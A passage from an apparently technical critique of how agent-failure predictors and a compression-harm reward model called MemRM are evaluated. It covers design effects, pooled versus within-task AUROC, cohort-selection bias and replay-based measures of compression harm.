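Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of events per task and ρ is the correlation between events from the same task. Dividing the number of events by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent events. Xu and colleagues report one web result on 87 events from the application Linear, for which they had 15 tasks, or about six events per task. If the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, and the 87 events are equivalent to about 25 independent ones. With balanced classes, this raises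 the lowest detectable AUROC from 0.67 to 0.83.

The value of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) let agents attempt the same questions up to 64 times and measured the correlation between outcomes on the same question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires combining several documents. The 87 events would count as about 35 independent events at the low end of GAIA's range and 18 at the high end.

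Adding tasks therefore helps more than adding events per task. Mustahsan and colleagues work out an example for average accuracy in which results vary far more between questions than between repeated attempts at the same question. In that example, spreading 400 runs over 100 questions instead of 10 lowers the standard error by 68%.

The design effect is exact for averages but only a rule of thumb for AUROC, so it is better suited to planning a test than to analysing one. For the analysis, the team should draw tasks at random with replacement, keep all the events of each task drawn, compute the AUROC, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, which deals with repeated tests on the same pigs, warns that resampling single observations can produce intervals that miss the true AUROC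 too often. If the claim is about new repositories, the team should resample whole repositories, but with only two, no resampling method will give a trustworthy interval.

These figures also give a rough size for the grid. A balanced cell needs 44 × 3.5 = 154 events, or about 26 tasks with six events each, so filling all nine cells takes 1,386 events. If each label requires one rollout, the cost at MemGym's prices is at most about $1,850, since continuing from a compression point is cheaper than starting over. If only 12% of events are SAFE, the cost rises to about $4,200. That is a large share of the $6,300 cost of a full comparison of five strategies, so the grid is worth building only if the team will reuse the evaluator.

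### What to fix before anyone sees the labels

Choices made after seeing the labels can make a useless evaluator look predictive. If such an evaluator is tested on many independent cohorts with 11 events of each class, about half the cohorts will have an AUROC above 0.5, and those will average 0.60. A researcher who keeps only those cohorts, or who reverses the score wherever the AUROC falls below 0.5, will report an average AUROC of 0.60. Xu and colleagues call their rule for selecting cohorts pre-declared, but it keeps only cohorts with an AUROC above 0.5, which nobody can identify without the labels.

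A dated, public registration removes most of this freedom. It should fix four things:

- **Cohorts:** every strategy, setting and application in the test, including those likely to fail.
- **Minimum size:** for example, 22 events of each class after dividing by the design effect. A smaller cohort counts as inconclusive, whatever its AUROC.
- **Metric:** AUROC within each cohort, with an interval from resampling tasks, and the value that would count as success.
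- **Direction:** a higher score means SAFE in every cohort. A reversed ranking is a failure, and anyone who wants to exploit the reversal must confirm it on new events.

The minimum size depends on the labels, so someone who has not seen the scores should count the classes. The registration should also account for the number of tests. With five independent test cells and a 5% error rate in each, a useless evaluator has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use the Holm correction, which for five tests compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. They also registered parts of their study in advance, including how they would split one corpus into training and test folds.

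Registering a test does not make it independent if the model's developers also run it. Developers usually run the cross-validation themselves, as *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* notes for clinical prediction. They can reduce this problem by publishing the model's scores for all test events before a second group produces the labels.

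## Measuring ranking within and across tasks

AUROC depends on which pairs of runs it includes. Researchers commonly pool all the runs of a benchmark and compare every failed run with every successful one. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use two bug-fixing tasks from Django, a Python web framework, to show how a predictor can do well on those pairs without reading any of the runs.

One agent attempted two tasks ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. The predictor gives every run of the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the second a score of 0.9. The twenty runs include ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 pairs of one failure and one success.

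| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 2 | Task 1 | 81 | 81 |
| Task 1 | Task 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Task 1 | Task 1 | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Task 2 | Task 2 | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.900. Within each task it is exactly 0.500, because the predictor gives all ten runs the same score. The predictor identifies the harder task but can't tell which attempts within a task will fail.

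A fair comparison of two memory strategies runs both on the same tasks, so a score that depends only on the task gives both the same average, however many tasks each one solves. To tell the strategies apart, an evaluator has to detect differences between runs of the same task.

### Why same-task pairs hardly count

Every pair comes either from one task or from two, so the pooled AUROC is a weighted average of two others:

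A_pool = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

w = Σ P_u N_u / (Σ P_u · Σ N_u)

Here u is a unit, the term Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use for one task attempted by one agent model. P_u is the number of failed runs in that unit, and N_u is the number of successful runs. A_within covers pairs of runs from the same unit, and A_cross covers all other pairs. In the Django example, w is 18/100 and A_cross is 81/82, or 0.988, so the formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

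Adding tasks makes w shrink, because the number of same-task pairs grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the total number of pairs grows with its square. If one model makes the same number of attempts at each of M tasks, the formula reduces to

w = (1 − V) / M

where V is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between tasks. For the two Django tasks V is 0.64, which gives 0.36/2 = 0.18. With 500 tasks and the same V, w would be 0.00072. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured 0.00068 in a corpus with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each.

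In all their main corpora, more than 99.93% of the pairs compare different units. The largest corpus has about 890 million pairs, of which 220,055 are within a unit. If a predictor went from guessing to perfect ranking within every unit in that corpus, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0001.

With only one run per task, w is zero. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that even a high pooled AUROC cannot then show on its own that a predictor detects anything about the attempt itself. Bulut rebuilt a published type of probe that reads a language model's internal activations after the first four tokens of its answer to a maths problem. Across 128 problems, the probe's pooled AUROC for predicting correctness was 0.849, close to the published value. On the 22 problems with enough failures and successes to compare, the within-problem AUROC was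 0.496.

### What failure predictors recognise

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran the same kind of test on agents, using three public collections of runs with repeated attempts. Two consist of coding tasks, and the third, LiveClawBench, covers ten domains.

| Corpus | Agent models | Runs | Tasks | Failed | Units with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | three Llama-3 models (8B to 405B) | 80,036 | 3,591 | 83% | 926 |
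| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 52% | 1,741 |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 58% | 500 |

Their own predictors use features from the first few turns of a run, such as message lengths, error words, repeated actions and the variety of tools. No task appears in both the training and the test data. For comparison, they built a "difficulty oracle", which ignores what happens in the run and returns the failure rate of the run's unit.

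If the oracle's score for a run includes that run's own outcome, the outcome is partly used to predict itself, so the pooled figure uses the failure rate of the unit's other runs. This doesn't work within a task. In the first Django task, the one failed run would score 0/9 and each successful run 1/9, so the ranking would be perfectly wrong. The within-task figure therefore uses the plain average over all the runs, which gives exactly 0.5.

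| Corpus | Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | first 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| SWE-agent | first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| SWE-agent | first 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| SWE-agent | first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| SWE-agent | difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| SWE-rebench | first 2 to 20 turns | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
| SWE-rebench | difficulty oracle | 0.974 | 0.500 |

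On SWE-rebench, the predictors rank attempts at the same task no better than chance, even after twenty turns, although the pooled figures look like modest success.

The oracle requires earlier runs of the same task, which a team with new tasks does not have. A more realistic predictor reads only the issue text and repository name, and its pooled AUROC is about 0.6 on both coding corpora. On LiveClawBench, a predictor that uses only the difficulty tier and domain assigned by the benchmark's makers reaches a pooled AUROC of 0.826. Predictors that read the start of the run reach only 0.732 to 0.752, so choosing by pooled AUROC would favor the predictor that never reads the run. Within task, the predictors that read the start of the run reach only 0.498 to 0.542.

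These predictors are simple, and a better one might extract more information from the same runs, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested monitors that other groups had designed. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that condenses runs into a finite-state machine, a map of states and the usual transitions between them, and measures how unusual a new run's path is. The paper reports a pooled AUROC of 0.799 on SWE-agent. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' reconstruction reached 0.806 on complete runs, so it reproduces the original fairly well. After one turn, its AUROC was 0.565 pooled and 0.507 within task.

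Shi and colleagues released EarlyEval, so it needed no reconstruction. On SWE-rebench, its pooled AUROC is as high as 0.72 before the agent has taken any steps, when the score can reflect only the task. Its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5 at that point and between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps. At the end of the run, its within-task AUROC is still below 0.58, while its pooled AUROC reaches 0.77. Another released monitor, by Sunny Dubey, was near chance even on pooled data for the first thirty steps and later reached a within-task AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57.

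Linear probes on the agent model's internal activations, which might contain signs of failure that the text does not show, performed close to chance within task. Their average within-task AUROCs over the first ten turns were 0.509 and 0.513 on two open-weight models. On the second model, the test would probably have detected an AUROC of 0.554 or more, so a weak signal remains possible but a strong one is unlikely. Three measures of the run's length so far beat the best probe on pooled data at every checkpoint, but were also at chance within task.

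The difficulty of coding tasks could vary an unusual amount, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also examined 10,832 customer-service dialogues from τ²-bench, four per unit. Scoring each dialogue by its unit's failure rate gives pooled AUROCs of 0.941 to 0.976 in the four domains. These values are inflated because each dialogue's own outcome makes up a quarter of its score. Without that outcome, the median is 0.855 over 18 combinations of domain, model and agent configuration, and the highest is 0.901. Difficulty therefore predicts failure well in customer service too. It may not explain everything, because *Automata from Agent Traces* reports a higher AUROC, 0.941, for telecom dialogues, although on different runs. The τ²-bench check included no monitor that reads the dialogue, so it doesn't show how well one would rank attempts at the same task.

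### Later in the run, and with weaker agents

The within-task AUROC on SWE-agent rises with the number of turns, but fewer than half the runs last twenty turns, so the rise could come from a change in which runs remain. To rule this out, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed the 63,657 runs that reached ten turns. Among these, the AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the signal does grow as a run develops. Training a predictor directly on pairs from the same unit helped little; it reached 0.547 after five turns.

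Agents that search the web show a sharper version of this pattern. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step on three sets of research questions. Halfway through a run, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the last step, stated confidence reached 0.85. Li and colleagues attribute the late rise partly to changes of direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one abandoned line of search, and confidence in an abandoned line says little about whether the final answer is correct. Their AUROCs pool different questions, so some of the 0.85 may reflect differences in difficulty. But when they compared only questions of similar difficulty, confidence still became more closely related to correctness after the last change of direction.

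An evaluator can rank completed runs of one task well if it has enough labelled runs of that task. On tasks held out from training, Gill and colleagues' evaluator had average per-task AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.95 across nine combinations of benchmark and agent model. However, it had about 33 labelled runs of each task to compare with, far more than a team would have for a new task.

Within-task AUROC also tends to be lower for stronger agents. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.66 between a model's capability and the within-task AUROC of its runs. The weakest model had an AUROC of 0.832, while the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. The 0.444 need not mean reversed ranking, because each model has only about 29 tasks with both successes and failures on average, and with three attempts per task, random guessing would give a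 standard deviation of about 0.08. SWE-agent shows the same tendency, with an AUROC after ten turns of 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest.

This is only an association, since the models differ in more than capability. It fits the difference between the two coding corpora, because Qwen3-Coder-480B is a stronger agent than the Llama models. The choice of features explains little of that difference, since using the SWE-rebench features on SWE-agent changed the AUROC by at most 0.035. A team that validated an evaluator on a weak agent should therefore test it again before using it on a stronger one.

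Training an agent to predict its own success has mostly improved its ranking of tasks. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for stating, at each step, a probability of success that matched the eventual outcome. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the pooled AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, depending on the reward, but the within-task AUROC did not detectably improve. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the same steps, so training can also help a model distinguish between attempts at the same task.

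Hathidara also controls for a step's position in the run, which can make a score seem better at ranking than it is. In ALFWorld, the untrained agent completed 20% of its runs, but only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs last longer. A late step is therefore more likely to come from a failure. Over all steps, a score based only on the step count had a higher pooled AUROC than the agent's stated confidence. The same error can occur with compression events if they are labeled by the outcome of the run, since long runs contain more compressions. Hathidara corrects for position by comparing only steps at the same position in different attempts at the same task.

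### When pooling hides good ranking

Pooling can also make a useful evaluator appear to rank worse than chance. Suppose an evaluator scores 40 compression events from each of two unfamiliar memory strategies, with SAFE as the positive label. Strategy A produces 36 SAFE events and 4 HARMFUL ones, and strategy B produces 4 SAFE and 36 HARMFUL. The evaluator ranks events fairly well within each strategy, with an AUROC of 0.75. The format of A's summaries lowers all their scores to between 0.1 and 0.3, and the format of B's raises theirs to between 0.7 and 0.9.

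| SAFE event from | HARMFUL event from | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 144 | 108 |
| B | B | 144 | 108 |
| A | B | 1,296 | 0 |
| B | A | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | 1,600 | 232 |

The pooled AUROC is 232/1,600, or 0.145, and it depends almost entirely on the score offset between the cohorts. If the formats had the opposite effect, with high scores for A and low ones for B, the pooled AUROC would be 0.945, even though the ranking within each cohort would stay the same.

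This problem also arises in other fields. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) separates comparisons within demographic groups from comparisons across them. According to *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025), inconsistent ranking between clusters can lower the overall AUC even when each cluster ranks well internally.

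Whether the 0.145 is misleading depends on how the evaluator is used. An agent that uses only strategy A could still benefit from it, if the threshold suits A's low scores. For choosing between the strategies, the low figure correctly indicates that the evaluator is unreliable, because B has the higher average score even though nine in ten of its compressions are harmful. A pooled AUROC below 0.5 therefore does not establish that an evaluator ranks backwards within any cohort. Xu and colleagues attribute MemRM's aggregate of about 0.43 on unfamiliar data to cohorts that behave differently.

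### What a transfer test should report

At a minimum, a test on new strategies or domains should give:

- the AUROC in each cohort, with a confidence interval and the number of events of each class
- the within-task AUROC, with w and the number of tasks that have both outcomes
- the pooled AUROC
- the same figures for a score that depends only on the difficulty of the task
- the same figures for a score that depends only on the cohort

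Confidence intervals matter even in the invented example. With 36 events of one class and 4 of the other, the AUROC of random guessing has a standard deviation of 0.154, so an AUROC of 0.75 in one cohort is only 1.6 standard deviations above chance. The average over both cohorts is 2.3 standard deviations above chance if the events are independent.

An average over cohorts is also a poor guide to the next cohort if the cohorts differ. van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, measured how well a model ranked patients with brain injuries at 35 hospitals by risk of death. The summary AUROC (strictly, a version of it for survival times) ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 depending on how they weighted the hospitals. They recommend an analysis that allows for real differences between hospitals. That analysis gave a mean of 0.77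 and a 95% prediction interval of 0.60 to 0.95 for a new hospital. A team about to try a new memory strategy needs the same kind of prediction interval for that strategy.

Within-task AUROC requires repeated runs, and only tasks with at least one success and one failure count. If an agent solves a task with probability q, then r attempts produce both outcomes with probability 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. For q = 0.9, this probability is 34% with four attempts and 65% with ten. On τ²-bench, between 29% and 41% of units had both outcomes after four attempts.

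For a rough cost estimate, suppose a third of the tasks have both successes and failures after four attempts, each with a three-to-one split. Detecting a within-task AUROC of 0.75 with 80% power would then take about 18 such tasks, or 216 runs counting the other tasks, and cost about $450 at MemGym's price for coding. Detecting 0.60 would take about 110 such tasks and 1,320 runs, and cost about $2,800.

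The events should also come from ordinary use of the strategy. Most of MemRM's HARMFUL summaries are artificial, and a reward model could get a high within-task AUROC on such summaries just by detecting visible damage.

The difficulty baseline can use the failure rate of the task's other runs, as in the oracle. For tasks the agent has never attempted, it can use another model's results. In the study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, two models' success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across the 500 tasks both attempted.

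The cohort baseline gives every event the SAFE rate of its cohort. In the two-strategy example, its AUROC is 0.5 inside each cohort and 0.90 pooled. It needs labels from the new cohort, so it can serve as a reference point but cannot replace the evaluator. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tested such a baseline on real data from 17 agent benchmarks. They predicted success from the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. When they gave every task the average difficulty of its benchmark, the pooled AUROC was 0.806, even though the score could not rank two tasks from the same benchmark. Giving all tasks the same difficulty still produced 0.715, because stronger agents succeed more often. The cohort baseline should therefore include the model's identity when a test mixes agent models.

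## Results on unseen memory strategies and on web browsing

MemRM ranks compression events almost perfectly on coding repositories held out from training, with an AUROC of 0.985. This is the only MemRM result on MemGym's project page, where Xu and colleagues present the model as a fast substitute for ten-minute rollouts. Their paper also reports two tests on unfamiliar data, one with memory strategies absent from training and one with web browsing. MemRM's AUROC over all events is about 0.43 in each test.

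| Test | Events | AUROC, all events | Events kept | Coverage | AUROC, kept events (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New memory strategies | 166 | about 0.43 | 44 | 26.5% | 0.714 (0.54–0.87) |
| Web browsing | 426 | about 0.43 | 87 | 20.4% | 0.748 (0.65–0.86) |

The 0.714 and 0.748 in the paper's main results table cover only cohorts in which MemRM ranked better than chance. The main text describes the aggregate results as near-random, and an appendix gives the figure, 0.43.

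"Near-random" is a fair description of these results. If the classes are balanced and the events are independent, the AUROC from random guessing has a standard deviation of 0.045 on the 166 events in the strategy test and 0.028 on the 426 events in the browsing test. An AUROC of 0.43 is therefore 1.6 standard deviations below chance in the strategy test and 2.5 below in the browsing test. Applying the design effect of 3.5 from the earlier planning example would reduce the 2.5 to 1.3. The aggregate results show no useful ranking, but they don't establish that the ranking is reversed.

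### The unfamiliar data

The strategy test covers sliding windows, observation masking, structured forms with several trigger settings, and a pipeline that masks old outputs before filling in a form. Xu and colleagues also ran these strategies on 20 bugs from moto, a Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent.

| Strategy | What the agent still sees | Compression | Bugs solved (of 20) |
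|---|---|---|---|
| None | everything | 1.00× | 12 |
| Sliding window | the first three messages and a window of 75 | 1.23× | 12 |
| Observation masking, two variants | all messages, with old outputs blanked | 1.08× and 1.16× | 12 and 10 |
| Structured form, two variants | a form in place of older messages | 1.50× and 2.28× | 12 and 11 |
| Pipeline | a form written after masking | 1.42× | 12 |

The 166 events may come from these runs, since the strategies match, but this is a guess. If it is right, all the data for the strategy test come from one repository. The table also shows that the strategies an evaluator would have to rank differ only slightly.

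The browsing test uses tasks from WebArena, in which an agent operates imitations of web applications such as Gmail, PayPal and Linear (a tool for tracking software projects). The agent reads each page as a text outline of its buttons, fields and other elements. In MemGym's browsing runs, the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which also produced some of MemRM's training data. The agent model was therefore probably not new to the classifier, but almost everything else in the test was.

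### How Xu and colleagues chose the cohorts

Xu and colleagues divide each test into cohorts and compute MemRM's AUROC in each one. They keep a cohort if its AUROC exceeds 0.5 and it has at least 20 events in the strategy test or 30 in the browsing test. The headline AUROC applies only to events in the cohorts they keep, and coverage is the share of all events that those cohorts contain.

The rule needs labels, so a team can use it to identify where MemRM worked after the fact, but can't use it to decide, without running the agent, whether to trust MemRM on the next strategy.

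Xu and colleagues call their rule selective classification and cite Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) for the method. The user sets an acceptable error rate, and the classifier gives no answer for any single input where its confidence is too low to meet that rate. Setting the confidence cut-off requires labelled examples, but the new inputs need no labels. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the classifier answered for almost 60% of the images, and Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee, with 99.9% probability, that the right label was among its top five guesses for all but 2% of those.

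Applied to MemRM, the method would accept the verdict when an event scored 0.99 or 0.01 and run the agent when it scored 0.60, whichever cohort the event came from. This could still fail on new strategies, because the guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples used to set the cut-off, and MemRM's probabilities were badly wrong on unfamiliar data. But a team could at least apply such a rule to an unlabelled event.

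The rule also inflates the result. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* warns that selecting subgroups by a criterion tied to the outcome and then testing them on the same data, known as circular analysis, distorts the test. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to a blanket ban on reusing data and cites a narrower condition, under which inference fails if the test statistic depends on the selection criterion even when there is no real effect. Selecting cohorts by AUROC and then reporting their AUROC meets this condition, whereas selecting them by size does not, because a useless classifier has an average AUROC of 0.5 in large and small cohorts alike.

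Xu and colleagues say they set both size limits in advance, but they also say the limits follow the distribution of cohort sizes and call the limit of 20 exploratory. Even a rule fixed before anyone saw the data would inflate the AUROC, because the inflation comes from using the same labels to choose cohorts and to measure AUROC. They could have avoided it by choosing cohorts on half the tasks and measuring AUROC on the other half.

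### The strategy result rests on two harmful events

The 44 events kept in the strategy test come from two cohorts with structured memory. Only two are HARMFUL and the other 42 are SAFE, which gives 2 × 42 = 84 pairs. The AUROC of 0.714 corresponds to ranking 60 of these pairs correctly.

AUROC can be computed only for a cohort with events of both classes, so each of the two cohorts must contain exactly one HARMFUL event. Raising the minimum size to 30 removes both cohorts, and no cohort in the paper has between 24 and 42 events, so each has at most 23. Together they have 44 events, so each has 21 to 23.

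Suppose a classifier assigns random scores to a cohort of 22 events, one of them HARMFUL. The HARMFUL event is equally likely to take any of the 22 ranks, so the AUROC is equally likely to be 0/21, 1/21 and so on up to 21/21. The selection rule keeps the 11 outcomes from 11/21 upwards, which average 16/21, or 0.76. For two such cohorts that both pass the rule, random scores give a combined AUROC of 0.714 or more about 70% of the time. MemRM's headline figure is therefore slightly below the average for random scores that pass the same rule.

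The reported interval of 0.54 to 0.87 is also too narrow. The usual approximation for the standard error of an AUROC comes from Hanley and McNeil (1982):

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (p − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (p · n)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A),  Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Here A is the AUROC, and p and n are the numbers of positive and negative examples. The standard error is 0.21 with HARMFUL as the positive class (p = 2, n = 42) and 0.16 with SAFE as the positive class. The two values differ because the formula assumes a particular shape for the score distributions, an assumption that matters a great deal with so few events. Either value gives a 95% interval that starts at 0.40 or lower and extends to 1. The reported interval implies a standard error of about 0.08.

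Xu and colleagues obtained their interval with a bootstrap, which can only reuse the same two HARMFUL events. If both were at the same point in the ranking, with 30 of the 42 SAFE events above them, resampling within each class would give an interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.85. That is close to the published interval, and almost all of its width would come from the SAFE events. It would not reflect the main uncertainty, which is where a third HARMFUL event might rank.

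Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold-dependent measures are uninformative with two HARMFUL events and limit their strong claim to the AUROC, but the AUROC also depends on those two events.

Xu and colleagues mention a cohort of 43 events in the strategy test, yet no cohort remains when the minimum size is 30. The cohort of 43 must therefore have failed the other condition, either because its AUROC was 0.5 or below or because its events were all of one class, which leaves AUROC undefined. It is almost as large as the two kept cohorts combined. Overall, the strategy test offers no evidence that MemRM can rank compressions made by a new strategy.

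### The browsing result is stronger, but covers one application

The 87 events kept in the browsing test also come from two cohorts, both on Linear. Here the classes are balanced, and both cohorts would still be included if the minimum cohort size rose from 30 to 40. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking, is 0.785, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing.

If the events are independent, the score from random guessing has a standard deviation of 0.062 on 87 balanced events, so 0.748 is four standard deviations above chance. Selection cannot account for much of the difference, because a classifier with no predictive ability that passed the selection rule on cohorts of this size and balance would average about 0.57.

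Clustering matters more, because the 87 events may be equivalent to only about 25 independent ones, as estimated earlier. In that case, the standard deviation at chance rises to 0.118, and 0.748 is only 2.1 standard deviations above 0.5. With the stronger correlations that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on general-assistant tasks, it would be 1.8 standard deviations above. The published interval does not appear to account for clustering, since the Hanley-McNeil formula gives almost the same interval for 87 independent events. Correcting for clustering would widen it to about 0.56 to 0.94.

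The two cohorts probably also share their tasks, so their results are not independent confirmations. If MemRM gave high scores to the contexts of a few easy tasks, the results would look better in both cohorts. A within-task AUROC would show whether this happened, but Xu and colleagues do not report one.

They call MemRM's threshold on these cohorts a deployable operating point, with an F1 score of 0.747 for HARMFUL events. That is only slightly better than the 0.667 a program would get on balanced data by always answering HARMFUL, since it would catch every harmful compression and be right half the time.

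The results on the other applications provide no support. Apart from the two on Linear, no browsing cohort with 30 or more events had an AUROC above 0.5. Leaving out those two and a third Linear cohort, whose ranking was reversed, 309 of the 426 events belong to cohorts that were either too small to pass or no better than chance.

### The cohort with reversed ranking

In the third Linear cohort, which has 30 events from summaries at 15 messages, MemRM's AUROC is 0.27. Reversing the scores raises it to 0.73. Xu and colleagues describe the ranking as systematically inverted and say the failure is recoverable in this cohort but not elsewhere.

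The evidence for a systematic inversion is weak. Assuming 15 events of each class, 0.27 is 2.1 standard deviations below chance. Guessing would produce a deviation this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. Across ten such cohorts, it would produce at least one 27% of the time, even if the events were independent.

The other two Linear cohorts also make it harder to believe that the ranking is really reversed in the dropped one. MemGym ran three memory settings on Linear: summaries at 15 messages, summaries at 10 messages, and a structured form at 10 messages. The two kept cohorts are presumably the latter two. If so, a real reversal would mean that summarising at 10 messages instead of 15 turns a reversed ranking into a good one, with the same application and agent, and it isn't obvious why it would. Weighting the three cohorts by size gives an average AUROC of 0.63, which may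 be a better estimate of MemRM's ranking on Linear than either 0.748 or 0.27.

Since Xu and colleagues chose the direction after seeing the labels, the AUROC of 0.73 is only a hypothesis until someone confirms it on new events. A test on about 50 independent events, half of them HARMFUL, would have 80% power to detect a true AUROC of 0.73. The original cohort contained fewer events than that. The result would apply only to summaries at 15 messages on Linear.

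### Possible causes

No published experiment separates the possible reasons for the poor ranking. Four explanations are plausible, and more than one may be right.

The pooled figures could be low because cohorts differ in their base rates and typical scores, as in the invented example where good ranking within two cohorts still produced a pooled AUROC of 0.145. In the real data, 95% of the events in the two kept structured cohorts are SAFE, but MemRM's calibration error of 0.85 implies an average score of only about 0.1 for them. If other strategies produced more harmful events and higher scores, comparisons between cohorts would lower the pooled figures. Pooling can't be the whole explanation, though, because Xu and colleagues also report near-random ranking within most of the strategy cohorts.

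The artificial damage in MemRM's training data may explain the failure within cohorts. Because the classifier was trained on summaries with half their tokens blanked out, it may classify a context with masked outputs as damaged whether or not the agent still needs the missing text. If it rates every masked context as equally bad, its scores cannot separate the harmful ones.

Real harm also seems to depend on the combination of summary and task. In CompAct-Bench, each of the four strongest summarising models caused the agent to fail between 31.5% and 40.5% of tasks that it could otherwise solve, but the agent failed with all four on only 7.3% of the coding tasks and 15.2% of the search tasks. Chen and colleagues infer that the models preserve different parts of the agent's working state, or represent it differently. They also found that, within a domain, the length of the history was almost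 unrelated to success after compression. A classifier would therefore gain little from recognising a difficult task or a long run, and would have to compare what the summary kept with what the agent needs next.

An unfamiliar format could hurt performance in a similar way even if MemRM had learned what makes information important. Its training inputs consist of source code, shell output and prose summaries, while the browsing inputs contain page outlines. Testing the format explanation for structured memory would require no new rollouts. A program could turn each completed form into plain sentences with the same content, and MemRM could score the events again. If the AUROC rose substantially, format would be at least part of the cause.

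The labels on the strategy events may also mean something different from the training labels. MemRM's training labels come only partly from the outcomes of runs. If the strategy events come from the moto runs, their labels are very unlikely to be the outcomes of those runs, because the agent failed on 8 or 9 of the 20 bugs with structured memory, but only 2 of the 44 events are labeled HARMFUL.

In browsing, changing the label from preserving the agent's behaviour to solving the task could even reverse the ranking. Without a memory strategy, the agent solved only 2 of the 15 Linear tasks; with one, it solved between 3 and 6. Preserving its behaviour without a strategy would mostly have preserved its failures, so an evaluator that correctly recognised unchanged behaviour would rank badly against a label based on solving the task. This would explain the cohort at 0.27, but it would also predict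 poor ranking in the other two Linear cohorts, where the ranking was the best in the test.

### Measuring the harm of real compressions

*Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) is an independent study that gives context for MemRM's scores, although it does not test MemRM. It uses TRACE, a public corpus of 590 natural compressions from an agent working in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Its predictors use only the agent's history before the compression, because the corpus does not include the summaries.

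TRACE measures harm by replay. For each compression, a program reruns the agent's earlier code to restore the state of the apps. The agent then continues for up to five actions, three to five times with the older context and the same number of times with the summary. A compression counts as harmful if the first three actions contain, on average, more errors and repeated calls with the summary than with the older context. By this measure, 344 of the 590 compressions were harmful.

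In one example, the agent was going through payment requests in Venmo. With its full history, it made no errors or repeated calls in any of the five continuations. The summary that replaced this history described variables holding the requests, but those variables no longer existed. Four of the five continuations from the summary crashed on a missing variable, and the agent fetched the requests again. In the fifth, it reread documentation it had already seen. A check for missing text would not catch the summary's error about which variables existed.

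The best predictor reached an AUROC of 0.66 on held-out groups of related tasks. To estimate how much of the harm was predictable, Pakhomov and Nijkamp split the replays of each compression in two and used the harm measured in one half to predict the label from the other. This gave an AUROC of only 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best predictor on the same label. Blocking the fifth of compressions with the highest predicted risk avoided 24.7% of the harmful ones, while blocking a fifth at random would avoid 20%.

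If a second measurement of the same compression predicts harm with an AUROC of 0.72, then MemRM's 0.985 is surprisingly high for a classifier that never runs the agent, though much less so if most of its HARMFUL examples carry visible artificial damage. Noisy labels would also limit any evaluator's score on real compressions, so MemRM's 0.748 on Linear could be a good result if it holds up. The comparison is loose because TRACE uses a different agent, a different definition of harm and a very small context window of 4,096 tokens. Label noise also pulls an AUROC towards 0.5, so it can't explain a real reversal.

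In TRACE, task difficulty has almost no bearing on how much harm a compression does. The correlation between the measured harm of two compressions from the same task was about 0.01, far lower than for the failure of whole runs. Position in the run matters more, as the first compression tends to do more harm than later ones. Whether the agent had already changed any data had no apparent effect after controlling for task and position. It had seemed to matter mostly because it indicated how long the run had lasted. The same check would be useful on Linear, where a low trigger can cause several compressions in one run and an evaluator could benefit from recognising the early ones.

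### The authors' conclusions and later work

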